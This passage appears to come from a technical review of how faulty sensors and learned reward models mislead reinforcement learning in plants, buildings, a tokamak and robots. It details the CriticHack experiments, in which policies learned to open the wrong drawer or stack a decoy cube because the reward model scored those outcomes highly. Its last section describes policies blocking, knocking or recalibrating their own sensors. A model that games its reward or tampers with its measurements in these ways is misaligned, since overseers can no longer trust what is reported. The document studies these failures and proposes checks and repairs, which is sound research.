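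Luo and colleagues report that the policy aimed to make the supply water as warm as possible, which also gave it a reason to run right up to the limit. Such a policy makes the water warmer whenever the supply thermometer reads too low. If the thermometer later drifts down by another degree, the water gets another degree warmer, and the recorded temperature stays at 45°F.

### Cooling load and other calculated quantities

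No single instrument measures the building load that Luo and colleagues used to group their hours. Engineers usually calculate such a load from the water flow and two temperatures:

Q = F × (T_return − T_supply) / 24

Q is the cooling in tons, F is the flow in US gallons per minute, and the temperatures are in °F. If water flows at 1,200 gallons per minute, leaves the plant at 45°F and returns at 55°F, Q is 500 tons.

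If the supply thermometer reads 1°F low, the measured difference rises from 10°F to 11°F and the calculated load from 500 to 550 tons. That 10% error is as large as the savings in the chiller study, even though 1°F is only about 2% of a 45°F reading. When the true difference is 5°F, the same error makes the calculated load 20% too high. A 2% error in the flow meter changes the calculated load by only 2%.

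The reward in the chiller study was total energy, so a wrong load didn't enter it directly. A designer who wanted to reward efficiency might instead use energy per ton of cooling. The same 1°F error could then change which setting looks better:

| | Lower flow | Higher flow |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, gallons per minute | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| True temperature difference | 10°F | 8°F |
| True load | 500 tons | 500 tons |
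| Calculated load | 550 tons | 563 tons |
| Plant power | 300 kW | 304 kW |
| True power per ton | 0.600 kW | 0.608 kW |
| Calculated power per ton | 0.545 kW | 0.540 kW |

The higher flow uses more power for the same cooling but gets the better score. The thermometer error adds 1°F to the measured temperature difference at any flow, so the calculation overestimates cooling by more as flow increases.

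Grouping hours by calculated load has a milder version of the problem. If the learned policy ran at the higher flow and the old controller at the lower one, the policy's hours would seem to have about 2% more load than they did. The comparison would match them with hours when the old controller did more cooling than the policy, which would add perhaps two percentage points to the apparent saving. Luo and colleagues don't report such an error. Daily switching would not remove it, because it depends on which controller is running.

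### Late laboratory results and soft sensors

The most important quantity in a chemical plant may be one that no instrument can read continuously, such as product purity, so someone has to take a sample to a laboratory. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) reports that plants typically take one sample every eight-hour shift or every 24 hours. A policy that acts every five minutes would take 96 actions between samples in the first case and 288 in the second.

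A *soft sensor* is a model that estimates the missing quantity from continuous readings such as temperature and flow. Some of these models are based on physical laws, but most recent ones are trained on past readings paired with laboratory results.

Soft sensors can become less accurate as the plant changes. Engineers then retrain the model or, more often, shift its output toward the latest laboratory result. The correction should be based on the estimate from when the sample was taken. Suppose the soft sensor estimates 96.0% purity when a worker takes a sample at 8:00. The laboratory reports 95.2% at 10:00, when the estimate has risen to 96.5%. The right correction is −0.8 points. Using the 10:00 estimate would give −1.3 points and cancel a real improvement of 0.5 points.

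If the reward depends on purity, the correction also makes the reward for the same plant readings lower after 10:00 than before. A learning algorithm that reuses old data would then train on two different rewards for the same result, unless the software recalculates the stored rewards.

Lawrence and colleagues point out that a soft sensor built on data from one way of running a plant may do badly when conditions change, and a reinforcement learning policy changes them by design as it searches for better settings. Data cleaning can make this worse, because engineers commonly delete outliers, which may include the only records of conditions the policy later explores.

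Few publications on soft sensors report using them in a working plant. Of 534 that Lawrence and colleagues classified by method, 13 did, while 414 used recorded industrial data and 107 used simulated data. Companies may use many soft sensors that they never write about.

Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, tested a different kind of soft sensor on a real distillation plant that separates methanol from water. They ran a physical simulator alongside the plant and used a policy learned with reinforcement learning to adjust the simulator's settings every five minutes. The policy's reward was higher when the simulated temperatures and flows were closer to the measured ones. Once the two matched, they read the methanol content of the incoming liquid from the simulator. On the one day of plant data they used for evaluation,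 the estimates fluctuated at first, but after the third laboratory sample the error was generally below 2%. A model trained directly on simulated examples was about 10% off throughout.

But a good match doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. The column's temperature depends on how much heat the steam brings in and how much escapes to the air. If the readings imply a net 90 kW, the steam could be supplying 100 kW with 10 kW escaping, or 95 kW with 5 kW escaping. An offset in the steam flow meter and a change in heat loss can therefore produce the same readings. Kubosawa and colleagues say there is no suitable criterion for choosing between these explanations, so they limit the method to quantities that affect the readings in distinguishable ways.

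Their reward also gives less weight to sensors that the simulator has trouble reproducing. This helps when a sensor is faulty, but when the simulator is wrong, the weighting reduces the influence of the correct readings that would reveal the error.

### What sensor faults did in simulated buildings

Simulations can show the damage from a sensor fault directly, because the software stores both the true temperature and the faulty reading. In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, an early study of the problem, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to keep rooms between 19°C and 24°C at low cost. In tests, they replaced some thermometer readings with random values between 10°C and 40°C.

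Energy costs fell as the faults became more frequent. In a one-room building with 80% of the readings replaced, the cost dropped by 11%, and the rate of comfort-range violations rose from 0.08% to 11%. In a four-room building, the cost dropped by 27%, and the violation rate rose to between 36% and 60%, depending on the room. Falsely cold readings probably led the policy to cool less. In a real building, the comfort records might come from the same thermometers and miss these violations, so the lower energy cost would look like a success.

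To address this, Xu and colleagues added two neural networks. One predicted the room temperature from earlier readings and actions, and the other chose between the prediction and the thermometer reading. With 80% of the readings replaced, this kept the one-room building outside the comfort range only 0.2% of the time, at a cost about 8% higher than without faults. Longer faults were harder to handle. When each fault lasted five steps, the worst room in the larger building was still uncomfortable 18% of the time, compared with 43% for the standard policy. The method also needs reliable data at the start, because the prediction network learns from about eight days of readings that the researchers assume are correct.

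A more recent simulation, *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026), found much less damage. It modelled 20 rooms over 30 days, using a fixed rule that increased ventilation when measured carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. It compared the rule's decisions with those of the same rule using the true concentration.

The two disagreed on 2.59% of decisions with normal drift and 7.00% with eight times as much. Even at the higher drift, the results barely changed. Energy use was about 0.3% higher, comfort was less than 0.1 point lower on a 100-point scale, and the share of time above the threshold differed by 0.2 percentage points. Unnecessary and missed ventilation partly cancelled out, and carbon dioxide changes slowly enough that a single wrong decision has little effect. With normal drift, smoothing the readings raised disagreement to 6.31% because it added a delay.

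These results are limited evidence of how a learned policy would behave. The controller followed one fixed rule and never trained on the faulty readings, so it could not adapt to them. The simulated sensors were also as likely to drift up as down. A sensor that always read 200 parts per million too low would delay ventilation until the true level reached 1,200 every time, and those errors would not cancel. Saad Saoud proposes testing such a constant bias next, and notes that the model's settings don't come from a real building.

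### Learned plant control since 2022

Evidence from real plants is still scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the chiller study as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

The largest reported savings are hard to compare, partly because each depends on its baseline. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) reports up to 28% less power than a rule-based controller, but only 8% less than a simpler version of the same learning method. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14% to 21% from a policy that Zhan and colleagues trained on recorded data and ran in a working data centre.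 It also cites a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres from model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the plant and doesn't need reinforcement learning.

A hotel system from late 2026 is an example of how designers now try to limit the effects of bad readings. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that chooses how far to open the chilled-water valves on 104 units. The policy runs in shadow mode, meaning that the software records its choices but doesn't carry them out, so its real energy savings are still unknown.

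The reward combines comfort, energy use and penalties for opening the valve and for moving it abruptly. When measured energy use E is above a target T, the energy term is −α(E − T), where α sets the size of the penalty. Otherwise the term is zero. Ali and colleagues chose not to reward energy use below the target, because a policy could then earn reward by closing the valve while the room became uncomfortable. This choice also means that a false reading of zero from a failed meter gives no more reward than a reading of exactly T.

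The comfort part of the reward ignores temperature errors of less than 0.5°C. If a thermometer reads 0.5°C low, a room that is 0.9°C too warm appears 0.4°C too warm, and the policy receives no penalty.

A separate network in the system forecasts temperatures and learns from new readings every five minutes. Five checks protect it, including filling in missing readings, clipping temperatures to a plausible range and capping how much the network can change in one step. A single bad reading therefore changes the network little, and the next good one moves it back. The checks would not catch a thermometer that always reads 1°C low, because each reading is plausible and repeats the same error.

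Ali and colleagues measure savings against the energy the building would have used under the old controller. They estimate this for later days with a model trained on weather and energy data from days when the old controller ran. The saving is the model's estimate minus the metered use. Over 46 days of data not used to train the model, the predicted total was within 0.07% of the real one.

This method doesn't need two controllers to alternate, but it is more sensitive to drift than the chiller study's comparison. If the meter begins to read 3% low after the model has learned from it, the building appears to save 3% even if its consumption hasn't changed.

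### When the training reward comes from a simulator

Training in a simulator avoids using the plant's instruments, but their errors can still affect the result through the data engineers use to build the simulator. The simulator also adds errors of its own.

Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a policy for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. It controls two units that generate heat and electricity, a boiler and a heat store. The engineers adjusted their simulator to match plant measurements, and over two days its energy totals came within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several of the adjusted values ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, however, which suggests that either the model or the measurements were wrong. The policy did better than the rule-based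 controller in simulation and worse on the plant:

| | Rules, simulated | Policy, simulated | Rules, real | Policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall | 1.1°C | 0.9°C | 1.1°C | 3.5°C |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

Three days is a short test, and the two real runs began with different amounts of stored heat. If a run starts with a full heat store and ends with an empty one, the plant burns less fuel during the test, which makes the controller look cheaper to run than it is.

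Correcting for that requires knowing how much heat the store holds, which is difficult because hot water floats on cold water and the store has only three thermometers. For example, if the thermometers at the top, middle and bottom of a 10 m³ tank read 80°C, 80°C and 50°C, the boundary between hot and cold water could be anywhere in the lower half. Depending on where it is, the stored heat could differ by up to about 170 kWh for the same three readings.

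Rewards for using the heat store well are also delayed, because the benefit may come hours later, when energy prices change. The policy had no forecasts of prices or demand. It switched the store frequently between charging and discharging and never used one of the two generating units, so it gained little from changes in the electricity price.

A fusion experiment separates training reward from real measurement even more clearly. A tokamak uses magnets to hold a plasma, which is a hot, electrically charged gas. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes policies trained in a simulator to control the plasma's shape in a tokamak in Lausanne. The policy receives 92 magnetic measurements and sets the voltages of 19 magnet circuits 10,000 times a second. The reward compares the plasma's boundary with the target shape.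 No sensor measures that boundary directly, but the simulator computes it, so the reward is available during training and is not computed during a real discharge.

The researchers tried a stricter reward for holding a steady shape. The original reward gave full marks to any boundary within a small tolerance of the target, while the new one gave full marks only to a perfect match. The average boundary errors were:

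| Training reward | Simulated discharge | Real discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Stricter | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation, but the error on the real machine was about a quarter larger than with the original reward. Each figure from the real machine comes from one discharge, so chance may explain some of the difference. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precise policy performed less well under those conditions.

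Better simulated results did carry over to the real plant in a harder task, moving two points in the magnetic field close together. The stricter reward reduced the position error from 3.46 cm to 0.27 cm in simulation and from 3.66 cm to 1.74 cm in the real discharge. But the policy lost control of the plasma after 0.58 seconds, which ended the real discharge early.

Tracey and colleagues also gave the policy a running average of the difference between the measured and intended plasma current. In simulation, this removed much of a persistent error in the current. On a real machine, it could compensate for errors in the simulator but not for errors in the current measurement. If the measured current is 1% too high, a policy that brings the average difference to zero will hold the true current about 1% too low.

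The boundary errors for the real discharges are estimates, because the researchers reconstructed the plasma's shape afterwards from magnetic measurements. A flaw in the measurements or the reconstruction could affect the figures for both the original and the stricter policy.

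## How measurement errors change what is learned

A policy trained on faulty rewards adapts to the errors in them. If the success detector mistakes every kind of failure for success at the same rate, learning usually slows down but keeps its direction. But if it mistakes one kind of failure for success more often than the others, training can make that failure more common.

### Errors that strike every attempt alike

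Suppose a detector gives a reward of 1 to each attempt it accepts and 0 to the others. Let p be the policy's true success rate, t the share of real successes that the detector accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. Successes contribute tp to the average reward and failures contribute f(1 − p), so the mean observed reward is

E[r̂] = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

Suppose a sensor gives a reward of 1 when it reports success and 0 otherwise. If it reports success in a fraction t of successful attempts and a fraction f of failed ones, a policy that succeeds with probability p receives an average reward of f + (t − f)p. When t is greater than f, the better policy gets the higher average. With t = 95% and f = 5%, policies that succeed 30% and 40% of the time average 0.32 and 0.41, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.09 but the order stays the same. If t equals f, the reward contains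 no information about success, and if t is smaller than f, training favours the worse policy.

*GroundedDream* (2026) trains robot policies on rollouts generated by a learned world model, with a classifier providing the reward. On 500 simulated recordings, the classifier judged 468 correctly and estimated a success rate of 58.4%, when the true rate was 55.2%. Those numbers imply 24 false positives and 8 false negatives, so the true positive rate t is about 97% and the false positive rate f is about 11%. If both rates stayed fixed, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 19% of the time, and one at 95% would appear to reach 93%, so an improvement of 85 points would look like one of about 73.

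### How much the errors slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect on speed for GRPO, an algorithm that makes several attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. In their simplified model, the success rate rises at a speed proportional to

(t − f) / σ × p²(1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The other terms are positive, so the sign of t − f alone decides whether the policy improves. As long as t exceeds f, the model predicts the same final success rate as with perfect rewards, only later. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a language model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when t was above f and fell when it was below.

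The spread σ depends on p, so the same detector costs more at some stages of training than at others. The formula gives these speeds, relative to a perfect detector:

| Detector | At 2% true success | At 50% true success |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures | 50% | 90% |
| Misses 30% of successes, accepts no failures | 83% | 73% |
| Accepts every success and 30% of failures | 21% | 73% |

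When 50% of attempts succeed, missing successes and counting failures as successes are equally harmful. When only 2% succeed, counting failures as successes is about four times as harmful as missing successes, because there are many more failures.

If a robot succeeds in 2% of its attempts, a detector that accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures will reward about 19 successes and 49 failures in every 1,000 attempts, so only 28% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. Raising that share to 90% would require cutting the false-positive rate to about 0.2%. It may be easier to use demonstrations to raise the starting success rate. If they raise it to 20%, 83% of the attempts rewarded by the same detector will be real successes.

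False rewards spread evenly over all failures average out, but this takes data. An engineer needs about 580 attempts with each policy to distinguish a 2% success rate from a 4% one by two standard errors if the detector makes no errors, and about 1,750 with this detector. Some real-robot experiments are limited to 30 to 90 rollouts.

### Why false positives usually cost more

Besides slowing early learning, a false positive can direct later rewards to the wrong part of a task. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) splits simulated tasks into steps and uses a vision-language model to check each one. When the model accepts a step, the reward switches to the next.

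With such a reward, a step that is wrongly rejected can still pass at a later check, but if a step is wrongly accepted, the robot moves on without having completed it. The planner that Hu and colleagues tested with a deliberately unreliable detector had the same weakness, although it involved no learning.

An earlier comparison in video games supports the same conclusion. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, either removed some of the correct rewards or added small rewards at wrong locations, and the added rewards did more harm. The two changes weren't matched in size, so the test doesn't establish how much worse false positives are. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the reward came from a model that compared the agent's actions with a written instruction, and agents received some reward for falling off cliffs.

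Huang and colleagues' remedy was to give each reward only once and only above a high threshold, and to reduce it when the signal fires often. This misses more real successes, but average scores rose by 67% with one reward model and 22% with another, though both did worse in one of the three games.

### Correcting errors at known rates

If engineers know t and f, they can replace the rewards of 1 and 0 with values that are right on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, use

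- (1 − f) / (t − f) for an accepted attempt
- −f / (t − f) for a rejected one

If a sensor reports success for t = 95% of real successes and f = 5% of failures, the corrected rewards are 1.056 for a reported success and −0.056 for a reported failure. The average reward is then 0.95 × 1.056 − 0.05 × 0.056 = 1 for a real success and 0 for a real failure. For rewards with more than two levels, the method uses a table of the probabilities that each level is measured as each other level.

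Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, converges to the best policy with these corrected rewards if the numbers of states and actions are finite. The correction makes individual rewards more variable, and the upper limit they derived for the number of samples needed is multiplied by 1/(t − f)². That factor is 1.2 for the detector above and 25 for one with t = 60% and f = 40%.

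For a task judged once per attempt, the correction only shifts and stretches the reward, so it can't change which policy ranks first. The correction matters more when errors distort the total over many steps. In CartPole, a simulated balancing task, the reward is 1 for each step that a pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. Wang and colleagues randomly replaced some of these rewards with −1. If this happens on 70% of steps, a step is worth −0.4 on average, and a policy gets the highest uncorrected reward by dropping the pole at once. At that noise level, an algorithm called DQN scored 17 with the uncorrected rewards and 186 with the corrected ones. With 10% of rewards replaced, the scores were 187 and 200.

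They also tested the method on Atari games with unknown error rates. Estimating and correcting the errors raised scores across five games by an average of 85% at 10% noise and 81% at 30% noise. The gains were uneven, and the Seaquest score fell from 409 to 262 at 30% noise.

To estimate the error rates, the software collects repeated rewards for the same state and action and treats the most common value as correct. This works only if the errors vary between repeats. If a camera misidentified the upper drawer as the middle one every time, the rewards would all be wrong in the same way, and the software would estimate an error rate of zero. The method also assumes that the error rates are the same in every state.

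*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. Its error model includes distortions that change which policy is best. For example, if a meter reads middling rewards as low but high and low ones correctly, a policy that steadily earns middling rewards can rank below one that swings between high and low and is worse on average.

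How errors cluster matters as well as how many there are. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained language models to write code and inverted some of the test results that served as rewards. When they inverted the results for whole groups of answers to the same problem, the average score stayed within about one point of the clean result at error rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%. These losses were smaller than the uncertainty. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. At a fixed rate of 10%, errors that affected single answers or single tests seemed to do more damage than errors that affected a whole group, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

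Plesner and colleagues sampled new errors each time the model was given a problem, so they did not test persistent errors, such as those from a camera with a blocked view.

### When errors depend on behaviour

The straight line assumes that f is the same for every policy. Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and the detector accepts its failures at the usual rate of 5%. It scores 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.59. Another policy never succeeds, but it has learned to hold the arm where the camera can't see the drawer, and the detector accepts 80% of its attempts. It scores 0.80, so training moves toward the second policy, no matter how much data is collected.

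A single false-positive rate can hide such an error. On the simulated drawer rollouts in CriticHack, Luo and colleagues found that Robometer accepted a larger share of wrong-drawer attempts than of real successes, but hardly any other failures:

| What the robot did | Attempts | Accepted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer, as told | 2,009 | 73.4% |
| Opened the upper drawer instead | 1,130 | 89.4% |
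| Failed in another way | 1,325 | 1.6% |

The failures have an overall acceptance rate of 42%, well below the 73% for successes, so t − f is positive and the theory for uniform errors predicts slow but sound learning. For wrong-drawer failures alone, however, t − f is −0.16. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 10% of the time and otherwise fails in another way would score 0.46, while one that succeeds only 20% of the time but opens the wrong drawer 60% of the time would score 0.69.

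Plant rewards have the same weakness when the error depends on the settings. In the chiller example, a thermometer that read 1°F low made the less efficient water flow look better.

### What CriticHack found on the drawer task

In the CriticHack experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how such a reward affects a policy, starting with one that had learned from demonstrations. This initial policy opened the middle drawer by the required 54 mm in 17.2% of 512 simulated attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed but pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. These outcomes were determined from the simulator's record of the drawer positions, which was not given to the reward models.

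They then trained copies of the policy on different rewards with the same algorithm and budget. In the main runs, each attempt earned a single reward at the end, which was Robometer's success probability for the last frame. As a control, other copies trained on the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The changes after training, in percentage points, were:

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
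|---|---|---|
| Robometer, final success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The control runs were there to check whether any training would make the robot pull harder on everything, and it did not. Each of the five Robometer runs increased wrong-drawer failures by at least 9 points, while the five control runs changed them by between −0.4 and +4.1 points. Someone who watched only the success rate would have concluded that the Robometer runs were going well.

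A second study used another drawer layout and started from a different policy, which had already trained on learned rewards, including Robometer's. The effect was smaller, with success up 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures up 3.8. Luo and colleagues compared the same starting scenes before and after training. Over five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Training had mostly turned attempts that achieved little into attempts that opened a drawer, whether right or wrong.

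The policies were then run on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each reward:

| Policy on the real robot | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. These trials show that the habit carries over from simulation to hardware. No policy learned from a reward measured on the real robot, so the trials don't show how fast the habit would develop there.

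### Why the reward model looked accurate

Before training, Robometer had passed a common test. It had a 0.850 chance of scoring a random success from the starting policy higher than a random failure, where guessing would give 0.5. The chance was 0.539 when the failures were limited to wrong-drawer failures.

The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in other ways, and Robometer separated successes from those others with a score of 0.914. So

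0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The common, easy failures conceal the rare, hard ones. After training, the hard ones are no longer rare.

Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. Luo and colleagues rescored the same recordings with an instruction to open the top drawer. Attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those that had opened the top drawer, now the right one, averaged 0.60. With an instruction to pick up a cup, every average fell below 0.02. *Robometer* trains the model on videos paired with the wrong instruction, but the video and the instruction come from different tasks. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene.

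*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that a low error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward a policy gives up compared with the best policy available.

Suppose, for example, that in 10 of 10,000 recorded attempts the arm stops in front of the closed cabinet, and the reward model scores those attempts 1 instead of 0. If it scores all the others correctly, its average error is only 0.001, because the behaviour is rare. A policy trained on this reward might learn to stop there every time. Each attempt would then have an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, so the reward model's average error on the policy's attempts would be 1.

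### Which outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain the drawer result with a formula that predicts which outcomes a reward will make more common. Many training methods limit how far a policy may move from its starting behaviour. One way to express this is to maximise

E_π[r̂] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and π the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ in the rollouts they produce, and β is the weight of the penalty on that difference. The solution multiplies the probability of each rollout by e^(r̂/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. High-scoring rollouts become more likely, and a smaller β makes the shift stronger.

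When β is large, optimization is weak and e^(r̂/β) is close to 1 + r̂/β. Let P₀(c) be the share of starting rollouts that end in outcome c, m_c their average score, and m the average score of all rollouts. Averaging over each outcome gives its new share:

P(c) ≈ P₀(c) × [1 + (m_c − m)/β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. On the drawer task, the starting policy's successes averaged 0.64, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all its rollouts 0.32. Both outcomes are far above the average, so both should become more common, even though wrong-drawer failures score slightly lower than successes. With β = 2, for instance, successes rise from 17.2% to about 20%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14.1% to about 16%, and other failures become less common.

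Under strong optimization, by contrast, the highest-scoring rollouts come to dominate. Suppose 2% of rollouts are successes that score 0.9, and 0.1% use a trick that scores 1.0, so successes start out 20 times as common. Both grow at first, but each trick rollout is weighted e^(0.1/β) times as heavily as a success, and this factor reaches 20 when β is about 0.033. Lowering β further makes the trick more common than success and reduces the rate of real success.

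Luo and colleagues saw this second pattern in a restricted version of the drawer experiment, where training could choose only among 24 fixed sequences of the random noise that the policy turns into movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. The falling success rate would have revealed the problem here, but in the main experiments the success rate was still rising.

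The formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. For the main Robometer runs, the full formula predicted a 7.2-point increase in wrong-drawer failures, and the actual increase over eight runs was 10.2 points. For a reward that combined Robometer with a success classifier, it predicted a 27.7-point gain in success, and the actual gain was 15.5 points. The formula can only reweight behaviour that the starting policy already shows, whereas training can also create new behaviour.

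### Competing outcomes in the stacking task

Comparing an outcome's score with the overall average makes sense for the drawer task, because a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other result. In CriticHack's second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a similar decoy cube lies nearby. The starting policy chooses between the cubes mainly by position, so stacking the decoy replaces stacking the target rather than some other result. Decoy stacks should therefore become more frequent only if they score higher than target stacks.

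Before training, Luo and colleagues used Robometer's scores to predict whether wrong stacks would increase. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of two positions, whichever red cube had been there. With the decoy in that position, its stacks averaged 0.67 and the target's 0.55, so they expected more wrong stacks. With the two cubes swapped, they expected no increase. They also expected no increase in a third arrangement, which mixed the near-red decoy with a blue one, because Robometer distinguished blue from red more easily and the policy chose the same position with both decoys.

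| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the preferred position | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in the preferred position | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Near-red or blue decoy, mixed | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Training on the true outcome removed the wrong stacks in all three arrangements. Robometer also raised success to 88% in the second arrangement and 84% in the third. So the same reward model, task and algorithm produced a good or bad policy depending on where the cubes lay.

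### A check before training

The rule needs only rollouts from the starting policy, so it can serve as a test of a reward before anyone trains on it:

1. Run the starting policy, for 120 to 512 attempts in these studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward under consideration.
4. Reject the reward if the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

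The labels can come from a simulator or, on a real robot, from a person watching the videos. One training run takes 5,040 attempts, so labelling a few hundred is comparatively little work. The check was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues had recorded the prediction before training. On videos from the real robot, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 for all its attempts, so Robometer would have failed the check there too.

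Across the restricted drawer runs, the gap between the wrong-drawer score and the average score predicted the later change in wrong-drawer failures better than the reward model's accuracy at ranking successes above those failures. The correlation with that change was 0.80 for the gap and 0.10 for ranking accuracy.

Training more gently does not fix the problem when a check fails. In the second drawer study, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of training, 2.0 after 20 and 3.8 after 40, as the policy moved further from its starting point. Stopping early would have limited both these failures and the gain in success.

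### Repairing the reward

The drawer reward fails because moving the wrong object earns a high score. Luo and colleagues removed that score by editing the scene after each simulated attempt. They put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, rendered the images again, and gave them to the same reward model. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer closed again and the middle drawer still shut.

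The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. The repaired reward therefore passed the check, and training confirmed the prediction. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own reward. On the real robot, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with the unrepaired one. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, no wrong stacks remained and success rose from 19% to 82%.

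Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from moving the objects back. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, cut the policy's successes to 25 out of 512. The starting policy had 88 successes, and in 85 of them it had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

In another repair, Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 simulated attempts labeled with their known outcomes, including attempts by policies trained on learned rewards. In the second drawer study, using this classifier alone as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score raised success by 15.5 points, so Robometer added no measurable benefit.

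The evidence for the check and the repairs comes from two simulated tasks, with between one and eight training runs per reward, and only the drawer policies ran on a real robot. The check also requires somebody to name the suspicious failure in advance. It would miss a trick the starting policy never performs, such as a way of blocking the camera that appears only after thousands of attempts. Editing the scene needs a simulator that stores the position of every object, so it can't directly repair a reward computed from a real camera. It also corrects only the credit for moving the wrong object. If the reward model scores a half-shut middle drawer as open, the edited images show the same drawer and get the same wrong score.

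## When the policy can affect its own sensors

A robot arm working near its sensors can cover a lens, knock a camera or peel off a marker. If the observed reward rises as a result, training makes that movement more common. A robot can also earn a high score for opening the wrong drawer without touching the camera or blocking its view.

### Three kinds of influence

| Influence | Drawer robot | Walking robot | Chiller plant |
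|---|---|---|---|
| The policy reaches a state that the sensor misreads | Leaves the drawer where glare makes it look open | Slides a foot, so the leg encoders overstate its speed | Runs the water too slowly for the flow meter to be accurate |
| It changes what the sensor can see | Holds the arm in front of the drawer | Kicks up dust in front of its tracking camera | Stops a pump, so a thermometer measures standing water |
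| It changes the sensor or its signal | Knocks the camera out of line | Lands so hard that the inertial unit shifts in its mount | Overwrites a calibration value |

These examples are hypothetical, but the measurement problem behind the sliding foot is well known. A reward for speed encourages foot slip and very dynamic movement, and *Discovery of skill switching criteria for learning agile quadruped locomotion* (2025) notes that speed estimates are poor in both cases.

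A policy's effects on its sensors last for different lengths of time. Glare stops mattering when the drawer moves, and a blocked view clears when the arm moves away. A knocked camera stays out of position until somebody straightens it, so it also makes the scores wrong for later attempts in which the policy did nothing unusual. Most algorithms credit an action only with rewards from the same attempt, which limits how strongly they reinforce knocking the camera. A plant that runs continuously isn't divided into attempts, so an action that alters a calibration value could keep getting credit for the resulting rewards.

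This can happen without intent. Suppose an untrained arm happens to stop in front of the drawer in 2 of 100 attempts, and the software gives those two a reward of 1 and the others an average of 0.1. The algorithm makes the actions from the two high-scoring attempts more likely, although it has no record of why their rewards were high. In the next 100 attempts the arm may stop there four times, and the algorithm will reinforce those actions in the same way.

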